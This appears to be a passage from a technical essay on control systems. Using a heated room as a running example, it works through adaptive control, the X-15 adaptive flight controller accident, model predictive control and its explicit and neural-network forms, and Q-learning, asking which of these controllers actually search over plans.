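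The distinction can be hard to see in the finished controller. In this room the ideal θ equals 1/R, so the MIT rule and the self-tuner both end up storing 0.2. Landau and colleagues show that, for some plants, an engineer can rewrite the self-tuner's predictor so that the algorithm estimates the controller's parameter directly. Whether the stored number is a setting or a description of the walls then depends on how the controller obtains the number and what else it uses the number for.

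### A search over parameters

Landau and colleagues describe the slow loop's task as a search for "good" parameter values, whereas Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search through possible outputs or plans. The MIT rule applies one value of θ at a time to the real room and adjusts it slightly. It never evaluates a sequence of heater settings, such as full power for two hours and then half power. For a given θ, the current temperatures determine the heater's output.

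Multiple-model adaptive control compares alternatives more explicitly. The controller stores several models of the plant, each with its own control law, and uses the law whose model has been predicting best. For the room, it might store models with R equal to 10, 5 and 3.3. If the room starts at 20 °C and the heater runs at 2 kW for an hour, the models predict 20.0, 18.2 and 16.5 °C. If the measured temperature is 18.3 °C, the controller would select the second model. It generates and scores several predictions, but it uses the scores to choose between descriptions of the room, not between courses of action.

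The table answers the five questions for the schemes that set θ.

| Question | Gain scheduling | Model-reference control | Self-tuning regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it store? | a control law and a table of parameters | a control law, a reference model and θ | a control law, the form of the room equation and an estimate of R |
| What does it predict? | nothing | nothing; it calculates the wanted temperature | the heat or temperature that its estimate implies |
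| What does it compare? | the temperature with the setpoint | also the temperature with the reference model | also its prediction with the measurement |
| What changes in it with experience? | nothing; the window switch selects the table entry | θ | the estimate, and θ with it |
| Where is its objective? | in the setpoint and the engineer's choice of table | in the setpoint and the reference model | in the setpoint and the formula that turns R into θ |

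### Dual control: acting in order to learn

A self-tuner learns only from the data its heating decisions happen to produce. If it holds the room at 20 °C with a steady 2 kW, it can determine R from the readings but not C, which affects only how fast the temperature changes. The controller needs C to work out how early to start heating on a cold morning. It could estimate C by running the heater at 3 kW for half an hour. The room would warm by 0.49 °C if C is 1 kWh per °C, and by 0.25 °C if C is 2. This experiment would use a little more electricity and make the room slightly less comfortable, but it would improve control later.

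Aleksandr Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, made this trade-off part of the control problem in a series of papers in 1960 and 1961. He called it dual control, because each action both moves the plant and affects what the controller can learn about it. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, an optimal action has to combine probing, which improves the estimates, with caution, which limits the damage if those estimates are wrong. They compare this with exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

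In principle, the problem has an exact solution. The designer treats the unknown R and C as part of the plant's state, and the controller keeps a probability distribution over their values. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the whole future, accounting for how each possible measurement would change the distribution and how later actions would use that change.

The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Five heater settings and five distinguishable readings give 25 combinations per hour and about 150 billion sequences over eight hours. Real settings and readings are continuous, which makes the problem harder. Landau and colleagues conclude that engineers can implement exact dual control only in very simple cases, and they regard ordinary adaptive control as an approximation to it. The approximation omits the comparison of future actions by their predicted results,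 which is the part of dual control that most resembles planning.

*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) proposes a method that needs less computation for a controller that faces one of several possible plants. The controller stores a control law for each plant, along with the probability that this plant is the actual one. At each step, it picks a law at random according to these probabilities, applies it, and updates the probabilities from the result. The controller must not count its own action as evidence. If it picks the open-window law and sets the heater to 4 kW, that setting does not make an open window more likely. Only the temperature that follows is evidence, because after an hour a room that started at 20 °C would still be at 20 °C with the window open, but at 21.9 °C with it closed.

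### The X-15

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller involved the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had almost no effect at high altitude but rapidly regained their power during the descent. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive system that adjusted its gains to compensate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the slow loop raised each gain until the control system was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The X-15 system relied throughout the flight on the same symptom that Ziegler and Nichols had used for one-time tuning.

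The system flew 65 times, and the aircraft responded in nearly the same way under almost all aerodynamic conditions. The designers had not needed accurate data on its aerodynamics. Pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the two with fixed gains, except in thin air, where the adaptive system damped its motions better.

The slow loop measured small oscillations to detect too high a gain, but a large command from the pilot could saturate the electronics and mask them. The gain then rose past its critical value and the control loop became unstable. Pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces, so saturation in one could leave no control over the other. On two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

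On 15 November 1967, the adaptive X-15 broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky), an electrical disturbance degraded the controls, the aircraft's heading drifted, and it entered a spin at Mach 5 near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the adaptive system then began to oscillate, which prevented him from recovering from the dive that followed.

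In that sequence, the oscillation came too late to have caused the spin. In NASA's account, the fatal loss of control also came after the recovery, and saturation caused it. Dydek and colleagues give the adaptive system a larger role. They simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The adaptive gains could not compensate and the simulated aircraft went into a dive, whereas a modern adaptive controller recovered. But the 80% loss was an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also point to failures in the electrical power and instruments, and to flaws in the pilot's interface that affected his decisions. The evidence that the adaptive system prevented a recovery is therefore stronger than the evidence that it started the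 accident.

### Dynamics missing from the model

Stability proofs for adaptive controllers apply to a mathematical model of the plant, and a real plant always differs from its model. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1982 paper by Rohrs and colleagues for the finding that such controllers can fail when there are small disturbances or when the model leaves out some of the plant's dynamics. Both the MIT rule and the newer rules based on Lyapunov's method had this weakness.

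The example room shows how this can happen. Take the plain proportional law Q = K (20 − T) and let the gain grow with the squared error:

dK/dt = (20 − T)²

The gain K never stops growing, because the steady heat loss always leaves some offset. In the room equation, every positive gain is stable, but the equation omits the 15-minute delay. With that delay, the real room starts to oscillate at a gain of about 6.3 kW per °C. Starting from a gain of 2, the controller reaches that level in about 21 hours. The oscillation increases the squared error, so the gain then rises even faster.

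A standard remedy is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small. If the gain stops growing once the offset is below 0.5 °C, it stays at 3.9, well under the limit. Landau and colleagues show a milder form of the problem in a simulation where the controller's model was simpler than the plant. After the plant changed, the adaptive controller recovered its performance except for a persistent fast oscillation. Filtering the data removed the oscillation but slowed adaptation slightly.

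### The sign of the actuator's effect

The MIT rule worked for the open window because the designer knew that more heat makes the room warmer, and so knew the sign of ∂e/∂θ. Annaswamy and Fradkov list knowledge of this sign among the standard assumptions in stability proofs. If the heater acted in reverse, so that a command for more heat cooled the room, the rule would keep moving θ the wrong way.

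Researchers suspected that a controller could not do without this knowledge, but in 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved that it can. A simple version of the idea applies to the plant

dx/dt = a x + b u

where x is the deviation from the target, u is the control action, and a and b are unknown constants. b is not zero, but it may be positive or negative. The controller is

u = k² cos(k) x, with dk/dt = x²

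As long as there is an error, k grows, and cos(k) keeps changing sign. The controller therefore pushes one way and then the other, with increasing strength. To see why this must end, multiply the plant equation by x, replace x² with dk/dt, and integrate:

½x² = constant + a k + b ∫ k² cos(k) dk

The last integral swings between positive and negative values whose size grows roughly as k², much faster than the term a k. If k grew without limit, the right side would eventually become negative, which is impossible because ½x² cannot be negative. So k must level off, and x goes to zero.

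The proof sets no useful limit on how large x becomes in the meantime. While the sign is wrong, the controller drives the plant away from its target, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

### PID controllers with learned tuning

Recent work uses reinforcement learning as the slow process that sets the gains of a PID controller. This approach suits plants whose behaviour changes too often for tuning rules such as Ziegler and Nichols's. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list it among the main ways of adding learning to a building's heating control. They cite an experiment on a chemical reactor with changing properties, in which conventional PID control missed its target by a wide margin while the learning controllers tracked it accurately.

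Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, trained a small neural network to choose the three PID parameters. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and four inputs describing the target and the current state of the plant. During training, the score for each choice is the average reward over several steps simulated with a model of the plant, with the chosen parameters held constant. To prevent abrupt changes, the controller applies a weighted average of the network's recent choices. In tests on unstable and nonlinear systems, the method was more stable and accurate than earlier PID controllers tuned by reinforcement learning.

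The PID law still calculates every control action, and the network only sets the PID parameters. If training ends before the controller goes into service, the network is a fixed function from four inputs to three parameters. The controller then works much like a gain-scheduled one, except that trial and error replaces an engineer filling in the table.

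## Model predictive control: searching over action sequences, live or in advance

The practical controllers so far respond to the setpoint in force at the moment, so none of them starts heating ahead of time. Suppose the heating keeps the room at 16 °C overnight and the occupants want 20 °C by 8:00. With 0 °C outdoors, warming the room at full power takes

10 ln((40 − 16)/(40 − 20)) = 1.82 hours

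If a thermostat's setpoint changes to 20 °C at 8:00, the room reaches that temperature at 9:49. For the room to reach it by 8:00, the heater has to start at about 6:11.

Someone could program the thermostat to switch at 6:11, but that time is right only for this weather. At −5 °C outdoors the warm-up takes 2.36 hours, so the heater has to start at 5:38. A controller using model predictive control (MPC) works out the starting time itself by comparing the predicted results of different heating plans.

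Starting earlier would also meet the deadline, but it would use more energy because a warmer room loses more heat. Between 5:00 and 8:00, holding 16 °C and then heating at full power from 6:11 takes 9.18 kWh, compared with 9.65 kWh for heating at full power from 5:00 and then holding 20 °C. If the controller has to minimize energy, meet the deadline and never let the room fall below 16 °C, the best plan is to wait until 6:11 before heating at full power.

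### From measurement to action

Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, list the usual parts of such a controller: a model of the plant, a solver for optimization problems and, where needed, a state estimator. At each control interval, the controller goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the present state of the plant. For the example room, the thermometer reading is enough. If a hot radiator also affected the room and had no sensor, the estimator would work out its temperature from recent heater settings and readings.
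2. Use the model to predict what a sequence of future actions would do over a fixed period, called the horizon.
3. Find the sequence with the lowest cost among those that respect the constraints.
4. Apply the first action of that sequence and discard the rest.
5. Take a new measurement at the next interval and start again.

The horizon usually moves forward by one interval each time, so engineers also call the method receding horizon control. With a deadline such as 8:00, the end of the horizon can stay fixed, so the horizon gets shorter each time.

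The controller discards most of each plan because the plan depends on the model being right and on nobody opening a window. Replanning from a new measurement closes the loop. A controller that solved the problem once at midnight and followed the plan until morning would be working open-loop, like the heater fixed at 2 kW.

For the room with hourly steps, the optimization problem is to choose Q₀, Q₁, …, Q_(N−1) so as to minimize

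ℓ(T₀, Q₀) + ℓ(T₁, Q₁) + … + ℓ(T_(N−1), Q_(N−1)) + ℓ_f(T_N)

subject to

T_(k+1) = 0.905 T_k + 0.952 Q_k

0 ≤ Q_k ≤ 4

T_min ≤ T_k ≤ T_max

T₀ = the latest measurement

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | horizon, in steps |
| k | step number, counted from now |
| Q_k | planned heater power during step k, in kW |
| T_k | predicted temperature at the start of step k, in °C |
| ℓ | stage cost: the penalty for one step |
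| ℓ_f | terminal cost: the penalty for the temperature at the end of the horizon |
| T_min, T_max | lowest and highest permitted temperatures |

The first constraint is the model. The second describes the heater, and the third sets limits that the occupants or the designer have chosen.

The designer also chooses the cost function. In *Differentiable Predictive Control*, Drgoňa, Kiš and colleagues (2020) controlled the height of a floater in an air tube, using as the cost the sum of the squared distance from the setpoint and the squared change in the fan command. With a cost of this form, holding the example room at 20 °C with a steady 2 kW would have zero cost. If the cost penalized the heat itself, the controller would let the room settle slightly below 20 °C to save energy.

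### Eight plans for one morning

A small version of the problem is easy to solve by hand. It is 5:00 and the room is at 16 °C. In each of the next three hours, the heater is either off or on at 4 kW, so there are eight possible plans. The cost of a plan is the square of the temperature error at 8:00, in degrees, plus 0.1 for each kWh used. There is no lower limit on the temperature this time.

| 5:00–6:00 | 6:00–7:00 | 7:00–8:00 | Temperature at 8:00 | Energy | Cost |
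|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 11.9 °C | 0 kWh | 66.37 |
| on | off | off | 15.0 °C | 4 kWh | 25.70 |
| off | on | off | 15.3 °C | 4 kWh | 22.51 |
| off | off | on | 15.7 °C | 4 kWh | 19.24 |
| on | on | on | 22.2 °C | 12 kWh | 6.13 |
| on | on | off | 18.4 °C | 8 kWh | 3.32 |
| on | off | on | 18.8 °C | 8 kWh | 2.30 |
| off | on | on | 19.1 °C | 8 kWh | 1.60 |

The controller selects off-on-on, so the heater stays off at 5:00 even though the room is already four degrees below the target. A thermostat set to 20 °C would switch the heater on at once.

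The model predicts that the room will have cooled to 14.5 °C by 6:00. If the thermometer reads 14.5 °C then, the best plan for the remaining two hours is still on-on. But if someone has been baking since 5:00 and the room is at 18 °C instead, on-on would overshoot to 22.0 °C at a cost of 4.75, while off-on would reach 18.5 °C at a cost of 2.52. The controller therefore drops its earlier plan and leaves the heater off for another hour.

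*A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (Schubert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of MPC as comparing a set of candidate action sequences by their predicted results and taking the first action of the best one. The paper's controller, which used a learned model to move simulated robots, drew its candidates at random. Random sampling is useful when there are too many sequences to list, but it may miss the best one.

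### Origins in the process industry

MPC began in oil refineries and chemical plants, where processes change slowly enough for a computer to solve an optimization problem between actions. Richalet, Rault and colleagues (1978), in *Model Predictive Heuristic Control*, described a method with applications in oil refining, the chemical industry and steam generators. Their algorithm identified a process's impulse response, which is how its output changes after a brief pulse at its input. It then computed the inputs that would make the output follow a desired trajectory.

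In the example room, heating at 1 kW for one hour leaves the temperature 0.952 °C higher at the end of that hour than it would otherwise have been. The difference shrinks to 0.861 °C an hour later and 0.779 °C an hour after that. These three numbers are enough to predict the temperature at 8:00 for any plan that starts at 5:00:

T(8:00) = 11.85 + 0.779 Q₀ + 0.861 Q₁ + 0.952 Q₂

The 11.85 °C is the temperature the room would reach with the heater off. An engineer could measure the three coefficients without knowing R or C, by switching the heater on for an hour and watching the thermometer.

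Charles Cutler, an engineer at the oil company Shell, developed a similar method called dynamic matrix control. The name refers to a matrix of response coefficients like these. In the email *Cutler's Matrix Control*, Cutler (2010) recalled the idea of using a linear program to control a process at several constraints at once. A linear program is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

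According to the summary of the book *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, Cutler spent weeks trapped in a Shell refinery during a strike in 1973 and tested the method on the refinery itself, where it worked "spectacularly". Shell kept the method a trade secret until 1980, but in a historical note (2025), the process control researcher Sigurd Skogestad dates its first presentation to a conference in Houston in April 1979, where only a limited group received the paper by Cutler and Ramaker. Skogestad adds that MPC is now the favoured method worldwide for controlling processes with several interacting variables.

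### Finding the best plan without listing them all

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. With quarter-hour steps and a 12-hour horizon, an on-off heater has 2⁴⁸ possible plans, or about 280 trillion. If the heater can run at any power from 0 to 4 kW, there are infinitely many.

Continuous power nevertheless makes the problem easier to solve, because the cost then changes smoothly with the plan. In the morning example, the cost becomes

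(20 − T(8:00))² + 0.1 (Q₀ + Q₁ + Q₂)

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimizes a quadratic objective under linear constraints. The single best solution in this example is to heat at 1.07 kW in the first hour and 4 kW in each of the other two. The room reaches 19.94 °C, and the objective value is 0.91. Heat added later has less time to leak out, so the best plan uses full power in the last two hours and supplies only the remainder in the first.

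One way to find this solution is to follow the slope of the cost. Starting with 2 kW in every hour gives 17.0 °C and a cost of 9.38. The response coefficients show how much the cost would fall for each extra kilowatt in each hour. A small step in the direction of steepest descent changes the plan to 2.45, 2.50 and 2.55 kW, which gives 18.3 °C and a cost of 3.48. Repeating the step, while capping each setting at 4 kW, leads towards the best plan.

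Practical solvers use refined versions of this idea. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, report that variants of a fast gradient method have worked well for MPC on small embedded computers. Interior-point solvers, which approach the solution from inside the permitted range, are another option. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) notes that they solve quadratic programs in polynomial time, so computing time grows far more slowly with the horizon than the number of on-off sequences does.

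Enumeration is clearly search, since the controller generates the plans, scores them all and keeps the best. It seems reasonable to call what a gradient solver does search too. The solver works on one plan at a time, using the slope of a stored cost to replace each plan with a better one without evaluating most of the alternatives. But it still generates whole plans that the heater never carries out, and it tries them on the model, whereas the MIT rule had to try each parameter value on the real room.

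The label becomes doubtful as the shortcuts improve. For some problems, algebra gives the best action directly, and no candidate plans remain.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

The best-known case is the linear-quadratic regulator, which applies to a linear plant with a quadratic cost, no constraints and usually an infinite horizon. For the example room, measure everything from the wanted steady state. Let x = T − 20 be the temperature deviation and v = Q − 2 the extra heat. The room rule becomes

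x_next = 0.905 x + 0.952 v

Let the cost of each hour be x² + v², so a one-degree deviation counts as much as a 1 kW departure from the steady heat.

Suppose that the total future cost, starting from a deviation x and acting optimally, is P x² for some number P. The best v now minimizes the cost of this hour plus the future cost of the deviation it leaves behind:

x² + v² + P (0.905 x + 0.952 v)²

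Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = −0.861 P x/(1 + 0.906 P)

Substituting this v back into the total, which must itself equal P x², leaves an equation for P alone:

P = 1 + 0.819 P/(1 + 0.906 P)

This is a Riccati equation, and its positive solution is P = 1.52. The best action is therefore v = −0.55 x, or in the original quantities

Q = 2 + 0.55 (20 − T)

This is a proportional controller with a gain of 0.55 kW per °C, plus the constant 2 kW that an operator might have added by hand. As with the cart's switching formula, the designer compared the alternatives in advance, here all possible heating plans over an infinite future. The controller stores neither the cost function nor the room's coefficients.

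The heater can only supply between 0 and 4 kW, but the formula gives more than 4 kW below 16.4 °C and less than zero above 23.6 °C.

### Explicit MPC: solving every case beforehand

Now put the heater's limits back into the problem and choose the terminal cost ℓ_f = 1.52 (T_N − 20)², so that it stands for everything after the horizon. Solving this problem for every possible temperature gives a control law with three pieces:

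- below 16.4 °C, Q = 4;
- from 16.4 to 23.6 °C, Q = 13 − 0.55 T;
- above 23.6 °C, Q = 0.

The middle piece is the linear-quadratic regulator's control law with the brackets multiplied out. The three pieces are the same for any horizon. If the regulator's first action is within the limits, all its later actions are too, because the deviation keeps shrinking. If its first action is outside the limits, the nearest limit is the best permitted setting.

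Karg and Lucia credit a 2002 paper by Bemporad and colleagues with showing that the MPC law is piecewise linear for any linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost. The possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries, and each region has its own linear formula for the action. The formulas are linear because, once we know which constraints are at their limits, the rest of the problem is a set of linear equations, so the best action is a linear function of the state. At a boundary between regions, a constraint reaches its limit or moves away from it.

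An engineer can therefore solve the whole problem beforehand and store the regions and formulas, an approach called explicit MPC. At run time, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and look up its formula, according to *On Linear Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control* (2026).

The difficulty is the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the horizon. Drgoňa and colleagues measured the growth for their floater:

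| Horizon | Regions | Memory | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 108 | 0.6 MB | 0.1 hours |
| 7 steps | 347 | 9.3 MB | 4 hours |
| 10 steps | 1,420 | 65.2 MB | 66.5 hours |

The number of regions reached 5,333 at 15 steps. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) reports similar counts for another problem, from 365 regions at 6 steps to 7,819 at 15.

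Better software has since made much longer horizons practical. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, Silva and Silvestre (2026) computed a control law for a spacecraft approaching another from up to 2 km away. The law has a 51-step horizon and 131,131 regions, but it takes up only 10.5 MB. This is about 80 bytes per region, compared with 46 kB per region in the ten-step floater controller. Part of the saving comes from storing only the first action of each plan and merging regions with the same formula. The law took 12 minutes to build on a desktop computer.

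Looking up an action in this table is also fast, taking 86 nanoseconds on average on the desktop computer. The controller checks which side of a boundary the state lies on, then moves to the next boundary, and finds the right formula after at most 21 such checks.

Silva and Silvestre also found that the spacecraft needs most of the table only briefly. In a version with 11 steps, every approach they considered entered a region with a single fixed gain within four steps and stayed there. With disturbances five times as large as they had estimated, reaching that region took six steps. For the rest of the flight, the controller, which was designed by solving thousands of optimization problems, does one matrix multiplication per step.

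A controller called "explicit" may still do part of its search while running. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes*, divide a nonlinear chemical process into nearly linear pieces and solve each piece beforehand. This leaves several candidate actions, and the controller chooses between them by solving a smaller optimization problem at run time.

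### Neural networks that copy MPC

A neural network can take the place of the table. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units reproduce the room's three-piece law exactly:

Q = max(0, 13 − 0.55 T) − max(0, 9 − 0.55 T)

At 10 °C the terms are 7.5 and 3.5, so the heater runs at 4 kW. At 18 °C they are 3.1 and 0, and at 25 °C both are 0.

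Karg and Lucia proved that large enough ReLU networks can exactly represent the explicit MPC law of any linear plant. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) proves the same for networks of HardTanh units, which clip their input between two limits, and finds that these networks usually need far fewer layers and neurons. One HardTanh unit is enough for the example room, because the room's MPC law is a straight line clipped at 0 and 4 kW.

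Engineers usually train the network instead of constructing it. They run the exact controller from many different states, record its first action each time, and fit the network to these examples. The copy is small and fast but no longer exact. Karg and Lucia tested this on two simulated systems and compared the average time each controller took, over 10,000 runs, to bring the system to rest.

| System | Regions in exact law | Memory, exact law | Memory, network | Settling time of network |
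|---|---|---|---|---|
| two masses joined by springs | 2,317 | 692 kB | 1.9 kB | 1.5% longer |
| pendulum balanced on a cart | 1,638 | 445 kB | 4.8 kB | 3.8% longer |

The first network had six layers of six neurons and ran in 1.6 milliseconds on a cheap microcontroller. A single-layer network with slightly more memory did worse, settling 12.5% more slowly than the exact law. Average settling time also doesn't capture some failures. For the pendulum, the network satisfied all the constraints from only about 95% as many starting points as the exact controller did.

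Gonzalez Arango and colleagues collected reported speed-ups of 2 to 5,000 times over live optimization. The largest came from a small simulated plant with one actuator and a 20-step horizon. The same study encountered the typical problem that a copy that is slightly wrong at the setpoint pushes the plant away from it. The effect would be mild in the example room, which would settle 0.08 °C too warm if the network gave 0.05 kW too much heat at every temperature. In a plant that is hard to stabilize, small errors can grow over time.

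An ordinary solver returns a plan only if it satisfies the constraints, to within a small tolerance. A network has no such check, so some designs combine it with optimization. Karg and Lucia propose a correction step that finds the permitted action closest to the network's output, which can require solving a small quadratic program. Another design, which Gonzalez Arango and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues, uses the network's plan only as the solver's starting point. This preserves the guarantees of MPC, with a reported twofold speed-up.

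A network can also learn from the MPC cost without copying a finished controller. Drgoňa and colleagues simulated their floater with a learned model and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the predicted cost. Training took at most 0.2 hours, and the network occupied between 13 and 21 kB. It followed a changing setpoint more closely than explicit MPC, but it had the advantage of a 32-step horizon and a nonlinear model, while the explicit controller had a five-step horizon and a linear model.

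### Identical behaviour with and without search

In this example, two identical rooms are at 18 °C, one with a live MPC controller and the other with the three-piece law. The live controller computes the plan 3.10, 2.42, 2.16 kW and so on, and applies the first setting. The other controller checks that 18 lies between 16.4 and 23.6 and calculates 13 − 0.55 × 18 = 3.10 kW. An hour later both rooms are at 19.2 °C, and both heaters go to 2.42 kW.

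The same thing happens at every other temperature, so two controllers can behave identically while only one of them searches. An observer who sees only the thermometers and heaters cannot tell them apart, however long the experiment lasts.

The two controllers also make the same mistakes. Suppose someone opens the window, which halves R, and neither controller is updated. Both rooms settle at 17.3 °C with the heaters at 3.47 kW. Every hour, the live controller predicts that the room is about to reach 19.0 °C and is wrong by about 1.6 °C. A basic MPC controller does not learn from these errors, because its model stays fixed unless a separate process, such as the estimator in a self-tuning regulator, corrects it.

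The table answers the five questions for the live controller and its two replacements.

| Question | Live MPC | Explicit MPC | Neural copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it store? | a model, a cost and constraints | region boundaries and formulas | network weights |
| What does it predict? | the temperatures that a plan would produce | nothing | nothing |
| What does it compare? | the predicted costs of different plans | the temperature with the region boundaries | nothing, apart from the clipping in each unit |
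| What changes in it with experience? | the estimate of the present state, and the plan | nothing | nothing |
| Where is its objective? | in the stored cost and constraints | in the problem that the engineer solved beforehand | in the controller that supplied the examples |

Different objectives, applied to different rooms, can produce the same stored law. If the room had twice the thermal capacitance and the designer weighted v² by 1.73 instead of 1, the calculation would give the same gain of 0.55 and the same three pieces. Someone who found the law without its documentation could not tell which combination of room and objective it came from.

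It is also possible to go the other way and write an optimization problem for a law that never came from one. *Strong Stationarity Conditions for Optimal Control of Hybrid Systems* (2015) uses this technique, known as inverse optimization, to rewrite piecewise linear functions as solutions of optimization problems. For the room, a suitable problem is to choose the Q between 0 and 4 that minimizes

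(Q − (13 − 0.55 T))²

A controller could solve this problem live, and it would behave like an ordinary proportional controller with a limited heater. The function it minimizes doesn't measure comfort or energy, and the controller doesn't predict temperatures. It is therefore easy to show that a controller acts as if it were minimizing something, but doing so reveals little about how it works.

### Changing the problem during operation

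The two kinds of controller act differently when someone changes the problem. In the morning example, suppose the electricity company announces at 5:00 that the price will be six times higher from 7:00, so each kWh in the last hour will cost 0.6. The cost of off-on-on rises from 1.60 to 3.60, while on-on-off still costs 3.32 and becomes the best plan. A live controller with the new price switches the heater on at once, while a law computed for the old price leaves it off.

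Changing a constraint has a similar effect. If part of the heater fails and its maximum output falls to 3 kW, warming the room from 16 to 20 °C takes 3.36 hours. Live MPC, given the new limit, starts heating at 4:38. A stored law computed for the 4 kW heater still starts heating at 6:11, and the room is only at 18.3 °C at 8:00. In both cases, someone or something has to supply the live controller with the new number, but nobody has to redesign it.

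As Schubert and colleagues explain, the same model can serve many goals because the way a plant responds does not depend on the goal. The number 0.55 is useful for only one set of priorities, but the room equation works equally well for reaching 20 °C by 8:00, staying below 18 °C or using as little electricity as possible at noon.

An engineer can prepare a stored law for some changes by adding the quantities that may change as inputs. Drgoňa and colleagues did this with the setpoint and the previous fan command. Their explicit controller could not use advance notice of a setpoint change, but their network took the next 32 setpoints as inputs and moved the floater early. Extra inputs make the table harder to compute, and they help only with changes the engineer anticipated. A stored law also applies only within the range of states the engineer computed it for.

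When a controller optimizes live, the solver's computing time varies, and Silva and Silvestre note that it can exceed the time available before the next action. Looking up a precomputed action has a known maximum duration, and engineers can check the complete law before the controller goes into service. These advantages matter more for a spacecraft than for a room, where the solver has minutes to spare.

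The remaining option is to rebuild the law whenever the problem changes. For the floater with a ten-step horizon, this would have taken almost three days. Silva and Silvestre's 16-step law took 89 seconds to build. If a computer in the basement rebuilt the heating law every night from a new weather forecast and new prices, the thermostat would still only look up its actions, but the building as a whole would search once a day.

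## Reinforcement learning and learned objectives

An engineer had to write down a model of the room and a cost function before calculating the stored MPC law. Reinforcement learning can produce a control law by trial and error, without a model of the room.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the method with a thermostat whose target is 70 °F, or about 21 °C. The problem has five parts:

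- The state is the room's temperature.
- The action is to turn the heater on or off.
- The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2 °F of the target, and 0 otherwise.
- The policy is the rule that selects an action for each state.
- The transition is the way the temperature responds, which depends on the action and on the physics of the room.

At first the policy is nearly random, and the temperature varies widely. After many trials, the thermostat might learn to turn the heater on when the room is below 70 °F and off otherwise. This is an on-off thermostat without a dead band, the simplest controller in the series, even though the training method is the most complex.

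### Reward and value

Suppose the example room has a target of 20 °C, with 0 °C outdoors, and the controller switches the heater fully on or fully off every quarter of an hour. For this shorter time step, the room rule is

T_next = 0.975 T + 0.247 Q

A room at 20 °C warms to 20.5 °C in one step with the heater on and cools to 19.5 °C with it off. The reward is 1 if the room is between 19 and 21 °C at the end of the step, and 0 otherwise.

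A reward scores only one step. If the room is at 10 °C, heating it for a quarter of an hour earns nothing, because it is still far too cold afterwards. The training process therefore has to count later rewards as well. It does this with the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. A reward of 1 at every step forever then gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

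A value function gives the expected return from each state, and an action-value function gives the expected return from taking a particular action now and acting well afterwards. The action-value function is usually written as a capital Q, but a lower-case q avoids confusion with the heat from the heater.

### One Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps an estimate of q for every combination of state and action. With one row for each half degree from 10 to 30 °C and two actions, the table holds 82 numbers. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, give the standard update:

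q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum is over the actions available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose the room is at 18.5 °C and the heater is on for one step. The room warms to 19.03 °C, which earns a reward of 1, and the nearest row in the table is 19.0 °C. The current estimates are 2 for heating at 18.5 °C, 4 for heating at 19.0 °C and 3 for leaving the heater off at 19.0 °C. With α = 0.5:

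target = 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

error = 4.6 − 2 = 2.6

new estimate = 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3

Only this entry changes. The next time the room warms from 18.0 to 18.5 °C, the update for heating at 18.0 °C will use the higher number, even though heating at that temperature earns no immediate reward. Repeated updates spread the credit to colder and colder rows.

Like the estimator in a self-tuning regulator, the Q-learning update corrects an old estimate by a fraction of a prediction error. The self-tuning regulator predicts heat or temperature, while Q-learning predicts future reward. Q-learning never uses the room equation, only the temperature that followed each action. The controller has to try both actions to learn about them, so it sometimes picks one at random instead of choosing the one with the higher estimate. This exploration has the same purpose as probing in dual control.

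### From a table of values to a thermostat

With enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the estimates approach the true values. Around the target, these are:

| Temperature | Value of heater off | Value of heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 18.0 °C | 7.3 | 9 |
| 18.5 °C | 8.1 | 10 |
| 19.0 °C | 9 | 10 |
| 19.5 °C | 10 | 10 |
| 20.0 °C | 10 | 10 |
| 20.5 °C | 10 | 10 |
| 21.0 °C | 10 | 9 |

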